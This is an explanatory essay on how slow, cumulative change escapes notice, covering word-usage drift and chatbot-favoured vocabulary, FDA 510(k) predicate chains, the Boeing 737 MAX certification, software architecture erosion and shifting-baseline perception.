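An estimate of s doesn't show why people prefer a form, so Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared groups of verbs. Adding "-ed" to a verb that ends in "t" or "d" repeats a similar sound, as in "betted". In a larger corpus, 9 of 19 such verbs were clearly becoming irregular, compared with 7 of 34 others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The gap suggests that ease of pronunciation often outweighs the convenience of a regular ending.

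They also tested the method on Spanish, where an official academy does set the rules. Without being given any dates, the method placed a change in selection within twelve years of each spelling reform they examined. It used the whole history, whereas a control chart has to raise an alarm while the data are still coming in. Writers had shown almost no preference between "ss" and "s" before the academy replaced "ss" with "s" in 1763, and the old spelling declined quickly afterwards. When the academy changed two other spellings in 1815, writers were already abandoning the old ones, so those reforms partly confirmed an existing trend.

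### Does the meaning of common words change more slowly?

A word's meaning can change while its spelling stays the same, and counting word forms won't reveal that. So researchers have used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Researchers can calculate a separate list for each decade and compare them to measure how much the word's use has changed.

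In 2016 William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky used this method to propose two "laws of semantic change". Common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, and among equally common words, those with many senses change faster.

A year later, Haim Dubossarsky, Daphna Weinshall and Eitan Grossman tested these laws with a control. They shuffled the texts so that each supposed decade contained writing from the whole period, which removed any real change of meaning between decades. Rare words still appeared to change more than common ones. The researchers concluded that the first law was largely an artefact of the method and that the second largely reflected differences in word frequency.

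This is probably because the numbers for a rare word are based on few examples, so two estimates of the same meaning differ more, and a researcher can mistake the difference for change. As a control, they used a null test, measuring something that hasn't changed to learn how much apparent change is noise.

The same doubt applies to another result from the verb study. Newberry and colleagues found that, among the verbs that best fitted the chance model, the rarer ones fluctuated more at random, and suggested this as a reason why rare forms are replaced more often. But rarer verbs also give smaller samples, which fluctuate more even if speakers' habits are steady. Guerrero Montero and colleagues acknowledge that their own method counts such sampling error as drift.

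Even an accurate count of a word can rise for reasons that have little to do with preference. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language*, point out that a word becomes more common when people write more about its subject, as military terms do in wartime. They adjust for this by measuring how much more common related words became over the same period.

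### Are chat models changing how people speak?

Some words spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the clearest evidence comes from academic writing. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of those published in 2024. Another study, of about 1.1 million papers, estimated that models had modified up to 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers and 9 per cent in mathematics papers.

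These figures mostly show that people let models write or edit for them. They don't show that people's own vocabulary has changed, which is better tested by looking at speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Words that models favour, such as "significant", had become more common in both, but the effect on the talks was only beginning to show.

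*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) covers far more speech, including 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. It estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, an artificial series built to match the word's earlier history. After ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" rose well above this estimate. A placebo test, which repeats the comparison on cases where no effect should exist, gave a p-value of 0.01. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common.

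Much of the talk in podcasts is spontaneous, so they are more convincing evidence than academic talks, which are often read from slides or a script that a model may have helped to write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports the same abrupt rise in "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" across about 740,000 hours of podcast episodes. Neutral drift is unlikely to explain why several words that chatbots overuse all became more common soon after chatbots appeared. It is harder to tell whether speakers took the words from chatbots, from text chatbots had written, or from each other.

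These words could spread even if speakers didn't prefer them. Suppose people choose "delve" over its synonyms 1 per cent of the time, a model chooses it 20 per cent of the time, and the model produces 5 per cent of what people read and hear. If people copy at random, their use of "delve" nearly doubles in the first round of copying, to 1.95 per cent. If the model's rate and its share of the text stay the same, people's use will be more than halfway to the model's 20 per cent after fourteen rounds. A small but constant bias in what people copy can therefore have the same effect as a preference of their own.

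The models' bias may come from people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research that found nothing in the models' design or training text that explained the overused words. The pattern was consistent with the overuse arising in a later stage of training, when developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. A follow-up study of one of Meta's Llama models linked the overuse to that stage more directly.

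## What happens when each new product is compared only with the last one approved

A company that wants to sell a new medical device in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most of the devices it reviews, the FDA decides by comparing the new device with an older one, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, by comparison with a still older device.

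### The 510(k) route

The 510(k) route is named after a section of the law that Congress expanded in 1976 to cover medical devices. The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, generally from clinical trials. Under section 510(k), the maker has to show only that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) explains that both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

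At first, the predicate was supposed to be a device from before the 1976 law. The FDA soon let makers cite devices it had cleared by comparison, a practice known as piggybacking, and Congress endorsed this in 1990. Makers don't have to choose the best predicate available. They can cite one whose maker has voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

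The comparison saves a lot of time. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) reports that in fiscal year 2006 the average 510(k) review took 54 days and the average premarket approval review took 283. Only 10 to 15 per cent of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

### From a drug test to a cancer test

Hines and colleagues, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warn that after several rounds of comparison a new device can be quite unlike the first one in the chain. They illustrate this effect, called predicate creep, with three products.

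In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, a kit that uses an algorithm to test for illegal drugs. Ten years later it cleared the BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software as substantially equivalent to the drug kit. The software helps doctors diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's blood results against a database of results from people with these disorders. In 2008 the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as substantially equivalent to the BioPlex software. Doctors use this test when they have found a tumour but don't know where in the body the cancer began. It compares the pattern of gene activity in the tumour with the patterns of 15 common types of tumour.

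Neither step was small in medical terms. The steps look small only if the reviewer describes the products very generally, for example by saying that all three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database. New York's judges could similarly liken a scaffold to a jar of poison because both were dangerous. So the chain is better evidence of loose comparison than of change too slight to notice.

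The FDA can also describe a device's use narrowly. Cytori wanted clearance for two devices that extract stem cells from fat, and cited predicates that harvest cells from blood and bone marrow. The company argued that all of them had the same use, obtaining cells from tissue. The FDA replied that the kind of tissue was part of the use, and in 2013 a federal appeals court accepted its decision. The FDA's choice of description therefore heavily affects how far a chain can run. Hines and colleagues complain that the law doesn't define "same intended use".

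### A hip joint with 95 ancestors

The ASR XL, made by DePuy, was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved in a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Surgeons abroad were already using it, and two months later Australia's joint replacement registry reported that unusually many patients needed a second operation. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent needed one within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the joint worldwide that year.

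In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the implant's predicates, the earlier devices on which its claim of equivalence rested, back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 heads and sleeves. Many predicates in the 510(k) system had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, so equivalence to them proved little about whether a new device was safe or effective.

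The last step may have mattered more than the number of ancestors. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the joint combined three features that the FDA had accepted in different devices. DePuy used "split predicates", meaning it compared different features with different devices. The combination was new, but the FDA did not require a trial of it in patients, and the finished joint shed particles.

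Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, say a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since it was evident in the Australian registry after nine months. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg calls for randomised trials of all high-risk devices and adds that even premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial.

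The metal-on-metal hip is an imperfect test of the 510(k) route because Congress never meant high-risk devices to stay on it. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule their move to premarket approval, but 19 types, including these hips, were still on the 510(k) route at the end of 2012. Combining predicates may be a problem for other devices too. The Institute of Medicine cites an internal FDA analysis that found more reports of harm, on average, for devices whose makers had cited more than five predicates. Complicated devices probably need more predicates and also have more ways to fail, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the harm.

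### The ancestry of a surgical robot

Lefkovich and Rothenberg studied the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot the FDA cleared in 2009, and found 50 different devices in its ancestry. Comparing so many devices technically would have taken a long time, and the public summaries leave out much of the detail. So they looked at product codes, the three-letter labels the FDA uses to group devices with the same intended use and similar technology. A new code in the chain suggests a new technology or use.

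The robot's ancestors had 15 different codes and included a surgical sponge and a 1981 system for destroying tissue by freezing it. Along one branch, freezing instruments served as predicates for instruments that cut and seal tissue with energy, which in turn served as predicates for computer-controlled surgical systems. Several branches met in the da Vinci family. Lefkovich and Rothenberg infer that a maker can greatly increase complexity by combining several well-understood devices into a new kind of device.

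They also suggest that companies could get clearance for intermediate "step" devices purely to use them as predicates for a more ambitious "leap" device, but they don't document any company intending to do this.

A researcher can use product codes to decide where to look for a large change, but still has to examine the devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg didn't establish whether a code changed because of the technology or for administrative convenience, and the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had applied the codes inconsistently.

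### Machine learning devices

The chains for machine learning devices are growing quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 used the 510(k) route, and 155 had a main predicate that the researchers could identify.

The 155 devices cited 141 different main predicates, of which 91, or 64.5 per cent, were machine learning devices themselves. Fourteen of the predicates were cited by more than one new device and, given the totals, each must have been cited by exactly two. Eleven of those 14 used machine learning, so 102 of the 155 new devices, or about 66 per cent, had a machine learning predicate. The other 53 cited predicates that weren't on the FDA's list of machine learning devices.

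The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain could pass through four or five generations in a decade. Almarie and colleagues traced only one generation back, so their study doesn't show how far any chain has drifted. Outsiders would often struggle to find out, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears).

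### What an ancestry can't show

A long or varied ancestry doesn't prove that a device is harmful. Lefkovich and Rothenberg didn't test whether predicate creep had made the da Vinci Si less safe, and they regard small amounts of creep as necessary for innovation. They note that the da Vinci had been on the market for over 15 years without a major recall, although their table lists 24 recalls of the Si in the FDA's middle severity category.

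A device descended from a recalled one isn't necessarily faulty. Pai (2021) found in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that every device then on the US market for giving patients nitric oxide descended from one that had been recalled for design flaws. Later makers may have corrected those flaws, but a family tree doesn't show whether they did.

The same caution applies to reassuring results. Pai traced the predicates of 2,721 devices that the FDA cleared in 2020 and scored how closely each device's description matched its predicate's. The scores were roughly steady from 2003 to 2020, and Pai suggests that the FDA's standard may not have changed. But the scores compare each device only with its predicate, so small differences could still add up to a large change over many clearances.

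The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that represent the texts. One pair of nitric oxide devices scored 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. If six such steps all turned in the same direction, the angle between the first text and the last would be about 84 degrees, and their score would be 0.1. If the steps turned in different directions, that angle would be smaller. We can't tell from Pai's yearly averages which of these happened.

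### The case for comparing with the last device

Shapiro (2014), a lawyer at a Washington firm that practises FDA law, defends the 510(k) route in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. He likens the route to the common law, with reviewers distinguishing predicates as judges distinguish precedents. He mainly argues that testing should concentrate on the difference between a new device and its predicate. A company that puts a new coating on a knee implant needs to show that the body tolerates the coating and that the implant still holds. Proving again that knee implants work would, in his view, waste money and delay improvements.

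Shapiro also argues that makers have good reason to choose recent predicates, because a larger difference means more testing. In a sample of 200 clearances, the median age of the predicates was 53 months. Using recent predicates keeps the comparison relevant to current technology, but it doesn't prevent creep, because creep happens through a chain of close comparisons.

His better answer is that between clearances, patients use the devices, doctors report problems, and FDA reviewers often require makers of later devices to deal with them. Government bonds had no comparable check, because nobody tested the pari passu clause until a dispute reached court. The check on devices works less well for a fault that takes years to appear, particularly if the next device arrives after only two.

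Recall figures don't show which kind of review works better. A 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices from the 510(k) route and 19 per cent involved devices with premarket approval. Shapiro objects that about 98 per cent of reviewed devices take the 510(k) route and only 2 per cent go through premarket approval. On those figures, devices with premarket approval had about 13 times as many serious recalls relative to their numbers. But those devices are riskier to begin with, as Shapiro acknowledges.

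The Institute of Medicine wanted to replace the 510(k) route. It objected that the FDA was judging new devices against earlier ones whose safety and effectiveness might never have been assessed, and that the agency's records were too poor to trace the chain of decisions. But according to Shapiro, it also said it wasn't suggesting that any cleared device on the market was unsafe.

### Adding up the changes to one device

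Makers also alter devices after clearance. The Institute of Medicine warned that a series of minor changes, none of which the maker had to report, could make the device on sale significantly different from the one the FDA had cleared.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) addresses this problem. By regulation, a maker needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. Under the guidance, the maker should compare each altered version with the device in its most recent 510(k) clearance, not just with the previous version. If the changes since that clearance together meet either condition, the maker should submit a new 510(k). Otherwise, the maker records the changes without a new submission.

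A maker who introduces several changes at once should assess them both separately and together. A new submission should also mention earlier changes that needed no clearance, if they affect features the first submission would have covered. For example, it should mention a reworded warning on the label, but usually not a different resistor on a circuit board.

This comparison is cumulative, but the reference version changes. Suppose the threshold is 10 points and each change adds 3 in the same direction. Under the FDA's guidance, the fourth change brings the total to 12, and the maker has to apply. If the FDA clears that version, it becomes the new reference and the total resets to zero. After twenty changes and five FDA reviews, the device would be 60 points from the original. The guidance makes it much harder for a device to change without review, but it doesn't require anyone to compare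 the latest version with the first.

In practice there are no such points to add up. A new material and a new label affect different risks, and the maker makes the first judgement about whether they matter together. (The FDA covers software changes in separate guidance and can approve some changes to AI devices in advance.)

Comparing every new device with the first one would flag decades of useful improvements along with any dangerous changes. As a middle course, Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose that the FDA map all predicate relationships and ask for more evidence, such as a small clinical trial, wherever a new device differs sharply from its closest predicate. That would catch large changes like the da Vinci Si, but a series of small changes could still go undetected.

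### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers build on earlier approvals too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. Under the FAA's changed product rule, an altered aircraft should in principle meet the safety standards in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker can use older standards if the change isn't significant, for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new standards would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA has to judge whether a change is significant in the context of earlier design changes.

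The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS. This happened on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

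The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the aircraft's certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It concluded that the changed product process worked for individual changes but didn't adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interact, or how pilots respond. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

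Boeing designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then during development extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

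Relying on one sensor would have been dangerous even in an entirely new aircraft, so fifty years of small changes don't fully explain the crashes. But the 737's long history did affect the design. Airlines employed many pilots who already flew 737s, much as offices had once employed typists who knew QWERTY. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its 737 pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present the MAX as a modest change from the previous model. In December 2020 Congress directed the FAA to revise the changed product rule so that it considers the whole aircraft.

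## How software moves away from its design

Boeing amended one aircraft design for fifty years, and programmers work on old designs even more often. Lehman (1980) reports in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* that about 70 per cent of US spending on programs in 1977 went on maintaining existing ones.

A program's architecture is partly a set of rules about which parts may depend on which. One part depends on another if it uses that part, so changing the second may require changing the first. Schmidt, MacDonell and Connor (2018), in *Multi-objective reconstruction of software architecture*, define a violation as an actual dependency that conflicts with these rules. In architecture erosion, a program's actual structure moves further from its intended design over time.

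### One urgent exception

Suppose a shop's program has three layers: the screens that staff use, the code that handles orders, and the database. Each layer may use only the one directly below it, so the screens can't read the database directly. If the shop changes how it stores stock figures, programmers have to edit only the order code.

One Friday the shop urgently needs a screen that shows how many of an item are left. To follow the rule, the team would have to spend a day and a half writing a stock function in the order code and another half day connecting the screen to it. A screen that reads the database directly would take only half a day, so the team allows an exception.

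The next programmer who needs a stock figure copies that screen. Because nobody has written the stock function, each later programmer can also either copy the screen in half a day or follow the rule in two days. If the first programmer had written the function, everyone else could have followed the rule in half a day. The team therefore saves only the first programmer's day and a half, however many copies it makes.

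Then the shop opens a second warehouse and splits its stock figures between two tables. By now twenty screens read the old table. To restore the rule, the team has to write the function and then spend about a day on each screen, working out what it relies on, reconnecting it and testing it. Undoing an exception that saved a day and a half therefore takes about 21.5 days. A reviewer who compared each new screen with the existing ones would have found nothing unusual, in the same way that New York's judges saw little difference between a coffee urn and a scaffold.

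Schmidt and colleagues describe a cycle in which erosion makes a program more expensive to maintain and more prone to faults, which leads to more erosion. A team that needs 21.5 days for repairs will probably be short of time for its next deadline, and so more likely to allow another exception.

### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman studied programming at IBM in 1969 and published three laws of software evolution in 1974, based on a single system, IBM's OS/360. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces how he revised and extended them until 1996, when there were eight. The laws cover programs that do a job in the real world, where people's needs keep changing, but not programs that only have to meet a fixed specification.

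Herraiz and colleagues list nine tests of the laws on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The table below counts the tests for and against each law and treats partial results as full ones.

| Law | What it claims | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | A program must keep adapting or it becomes less satisfactory | 9 | 0 |
| 2. Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless people work to control it | 1 | 8 |
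| 3. Self-regulation | Feedback regulates how the program evolves | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Organisational stability | The rate of work stays roughly constant | 2 | 7 |
| 5. Familiarity | People's need to stay familiar with the program limits its growth | 3 | 5 |
| 6. Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | 9 | 0 |
| 7. Declining quality | Quality appears to fall unless people adapt the program to its surroundings | 1 | 3 |
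| 8. Feedback system | Development involves many people and feedback loops | 1 | 1 |

In one test, the fifth law held for minor releases of the Linux kernel but not for major ones, so the test counts both for and against it. Tests have largely supported the first and sixth laws, but this is partly because researchers tend to choose projects that people are still working on.

The second law matters most for erosion, and much of the evidence against it is indirect. If rising complexity makes every change harder, a program's growth should slow. Linux grew faster and faster for years, and so did about 40 per cent of 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge. But a program can grow faster because more people are working on it, even if each of them finds the work harder.

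A later study of Linux measured complexity directly, by counting the possible paths through each function, and found that the average was falling. Programmers had added many small, simple functions, which lowered the average without making the old ones simpler. Commercial programs may fit the law better, since a 1988 thesis on the Unix operating system found the predicted slowdown only in the commercial versions.

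In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) followed glibc, a library of basic functions used by most Linux systems, from 1991 to 2011. They used the length of the typical file as a rough measure of complexity. This length rose until about 1998 and then levelled off, although the library as a whole kept growing until 2005. They found no evidence that changes were getting harder to make.

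This doesn't refute the second law, because the law allows for people working to control complexity. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues say they would have to examine the individual changes to learn whether the law had failed or programmers had been simplifying the code. Supporters of the law could credit simplification in any project whose complexity stays flat, which makes the law very hard to disprove.

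Other results are mixed. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a study of 108 small open-source projects in which structural complexity rose in one group of 38. Programs also change in large jumps as well as small steps, although Lehman expected growth to be statistically smooth. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) reports runs of 50 changes in which a measure of the code's disorder doubled and then fell by 10 to 50 per cent.

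### Decay in a telephone switching system

In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Stephen Eick and four colleagues found better evidence that programs become harder to change. They examined more than fifteen years of recorded changes to the software of a commercial telephone switching system. They call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be.

In the part of the system that Eick and colleagues studied most closely, the chance that a change would affect more than one file rose from under 2 per cent in 1989 to over 5 per cent in 1996. A programmer who edits several files needs to understand more of the program, and the researchers found that such changes took more effort. Modules that programmers had changed often and recently also had more faults.

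Eick and colleagues call their evidence mixed but persuasive on the whole. Even in 1996, the great majority of changes affected a single file. The features customers wanted may also have become more complicated, which would spread changes over more files even in a well-maintained program.

### What researchers and developers say about erosion

*Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews 73 studies published between 2006 and May 2019 and sorts the causes of erosion into 13 groups. The most common is violation of the architecture, which 18 of the studies mention. But 30 of the studies define erosion that way, so violation is closer to a description of erosion than a cause.

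The other common causes better explain why people break the rules. In 13 studies, the cause was technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, often taken to meet a deadline. In 11, it was lost knowledge, because nobody wrote down the design or the people who understood it had left. Problems with requirements also appear in 11 studies, usually because the requirements were unforeseen or conflicted with each other.

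The mapping study groups the consequences into eight kinds. Researchers most often mention declining quality, particularly code that is harder to maintain, but also higher costs and failed projects. These effects may appear only after what Li and colleagues call an "incubation period", when a program can run well even though its structure has eroded. During this period users have no reason to complain and managers have little reason to pay for repairs.

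Methods for detecting erosion fall into four groups. The first compares the code with the intended design, the second compares versions of the program, the third looks for faults and structural defects that tend to accompany erosion, and the fourth checks whether the code still follows recorded design decisions. Of the 73 studies, 60 have only academic authors. The counts of causes measure how often researchers mention each one, which may differ from how often it occurs.

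The same research group gathered developers' views from 80 online forum posts, 10 survey answers and 4 interviews for *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Developers most often blamed ill-judged changes to the architecture (22 mentions), flaws in the original design (15) and poor management (13). The main consequences were code that was hard to understand and maintain (20), worse performance or reliability (13) and the enormous cost of reorganising the code (11). One developer warned that this cost was "possibly even too high to contemplate", which would leave the system stuck. The researchers found these people by searching for words such as "erosion" and "decay", so they were unlikely to hear from teams that hadn't noticed erosion.

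### When users rely on accidents

The shop's programmers could restore their rule because they controlled all twenty screens. Most large programs also have outside users whose own code depends on them. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed what programmers call Hyrum's law: when an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its makers have promised.

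Version 3.6 of the programming language Python, for example, released in 2016, introduced a new way of storing dictionaries, which are collections of names paired with values. The change was meant to save memory, but as a side effect, dictionaries kept their items in the order a program had added them. The documentation warned programmers not to rely on this order. The maintainers officially guaranteed it in the next version, so later maintainers have to preserve it even if they find a better storage method that would lose it.

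The designers of another language, Go, tried to prevent this kind of lock-in. They varied the order in which a program goes through Go's equivalent of a dictionary, so programmers quickly discover that they can't depend on that order.

Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb, not a measured result. It doesn't specify how many users are enough, so no example could prove it wrong. But it explains why undoing an accidental change can cause as much trouble as making a deliberate one.

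### What version numbers promise

Many developers of software libraries use semantic versioning to tell users when an update might break their code. In a version number such as 2.4.1, they raise the first number for a breaking change, which can stop existing code from working, the second for new features that leave old uses intact, and the third for bug fixes. An update from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 should therefore be safe.

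Three large studies of Java libraries reached different conclusions. Steven Raemaekers and colleagues (2014) examined seven years of releases in Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. Laerte Xavier and colleagues (2017) studied 317 libraries. Lina Ochoa and colleagues (2022) repeated the first study with a revised method and seven more years of data, covering 119,879 updates.

| Study | How common breaking changes were | Change over time |
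|---|---|---|
| Raemaekers and colleagues | In 35.8% of major releases, 35.7% of minor ones and 23.8% of repairs | Makers followed the numbering rules only slightly better |
| Xavier and colleagues | 14.78% of changes to interfaces were breaking | Breaking changes became more frequent |
| Ochoa and colleagues | 83.4% of updates followed the numbering rules | Makers followed the rules significantly better |

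The percentages conflict partly because they measure different things. Raemaekers and colleagues counted releases with at least one breaking change, while Xavier and colleagues counted individual changes. Ochoa and colleagues counted updates that followed the rules for their version number, which allow a major release to contain many breaking changes. But the findings of the first and third studies still conflict on whether version numbers are informative. The later study deserves more weight because it corrected limitations in the earlier method and covers more years.

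Two of the three studies measured how many users were affected, and both found few. Xavier and colleagues put the share at 2.54 per cent of the programs that used the libraries, and Ochoa and colleagues at 7.9 per cent, since most breaking changes affected functions that those programs didn't use. But all three studies looked for changes to the declared interface, such as a removed function. They would have missed a function that still existed but returned its results in a different order, which is the kind of change Hyrum's law is about.

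Libraries also depend on other libraries, so a breaking change in one can affect people who have never heard of it. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) suggests that these dependency networks may follow Lehman's laws of change, growth and complexity. Programmers can postpone updating a library, but users of AI models served online often can't postpone a model update.

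### What the defences see and miss

Regression tests are the usual defence against unwanted changes in behaviour. Each test runs part of the program on fixed inputs and compares the result with a stored one. The comparison is cumulative because the stored result remains the reference until somebody edits it.

In the shop example, every regression test could pass, because all twenty screens show the right numbers. Tests of behaviour don't reveal how the program is organised, and they miss any behaviour that nobody thought to test. Programmers also replace the stored result whenever they change the program's behaviour on purpose. Some speed tests compare each release only with the previous one, so they can miss a long series of small slowdowns.

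An automated check of dependency rules would have flagged the shop's first exception that Friday. But it can't show whether the rules are any good, and it may miss an indirect dependency, such as when two parts exchange data through a shared file.

Few teams seem to use such checks. In *Software Architecture in Practice*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 practitioners at 21 organisations and found that automated checking was rare and that some organisations relied heavily on periodic manual inspection. Descriptions of the intended design were often out of date, partly because of deadlines, so an automated check would have had nothing reliable to compare the code with. Some organisations refuse to accept new code until its author has updated the design documents.

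Some of the practitioners used whitelists to exempt special cases from measures of architectural quality. A whitelist is reasonable if a rule doesn't suit a particular part of the program, but it could also have made the shop's exception permanent. Recording the existing violations and blocking any new ones is stricter, and would have stopped the copying after the first screen.

The intended design can change too. Li and colleagues' mapping study measures erosion against the design a team currently wants, rather than the one it first wrote down. This is sensible because needs change, but it also means a team can remove a violation by rewriting the rule. A medical device's reference version also changes each time the FDA clears an altered device, but in that case an outside body has to agree to the change.

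Periodic restructuring can reverse erosion that the other defences missed. *Research trends in structural software complexity* cites a redesign of the Mozilla web browser that made its parts less dependent on one another, and they stayed that way as the program grew. Eick and colleagues also found tentative signs that this kind of upkeep slows decay. But restructuring takes a lot of work. One developer in Li and colleagues' study said that rewriting the program was normally the worst case, and that stopping all new development, writing tests and then redesigning the whole program was a cumbersome alternative. Developers may also remove an odd behaviour without knowing that users rely on it.

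### Code written with AI

There is still little evidence on whether AI-written code speeds up or slows down erosion. GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, examined 211 million changed lines in *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025). Between 2021 and 2024, copied lines rose from 8.3 to 12.3 per cent of changed lines, while moved lines, a sign of reorganisation, fell from 25 per cent to under 10. AI assistants spread during those years, but GitClear didn't separate AI-written code from the rest.

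*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison by matching about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted. The analysis suggests that the extra complexity later slowed the projects down. Projects that chose Cursor may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed.

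*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) found no such harm in an experiment. Programmers, most of them professionals, added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. Other programmers, assigned at random to the resulting code, then extended it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code did not differ significantly in speed from the rest, and the quality of their work was similar. This is good evidence about one handover of one feature, but erosion usually builds up over many handovers.

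All three studies cover tools from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems write far more code with less supervision. None compared the code with an intended design. An AI system that copies the nearest working example could spread an exception like the shop's faster than people would. It could also do the tedious work of reconnecting twenty screens, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

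## Why people inside a slow change fail to notice it

Once twenty of the shop's screens read the database directly, a newly hired programmer would probably have assumed that was the normal way to write a screen. People tend to judge a situation by what they have seen recently, so their standard shifts with the change. They may also widen a category such as "defect" as examples become rarer, or narrow it as examples become more common. In organisations, people may also notice every warning sign, review it properly and agree each time that it is acceptable.

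### A standard of comparison that moves

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses from that level. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. As a result, scientists underestimate the total loss and set recovery targets too low.

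Pauly's short essay offered an anecdote as evidence. In the 1920s, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden, where the species later almost disappeared. Ten years after the essay, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Asked which species had once been abundant but were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many as the youngest. Some gap would appear even if everyone's memory were perfect, because older people have had longer to watch species decline. But few of the young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common, so the older fishers' knowledge had not reached them.

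A person's baseline can also move within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared the week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that time of year. People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season, or unusually hot in hot and humid conditions. But they stopped remarking on unusual temperatures that had recurred for about five years.

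Moore and colleagues estimate from this pattern that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced two to eight years ago, and especially two to four years ago. Suppose a town's winters warm by 0.05 degrees a year for eighty years, or 4 degrees in total. Someone who compares each winter with the average of those from two to eight years earlier is looking back about five years, so winters will seem only about a quarter of a degree warmer than normal on average. Random year-to-year variation will easily hide that difference.

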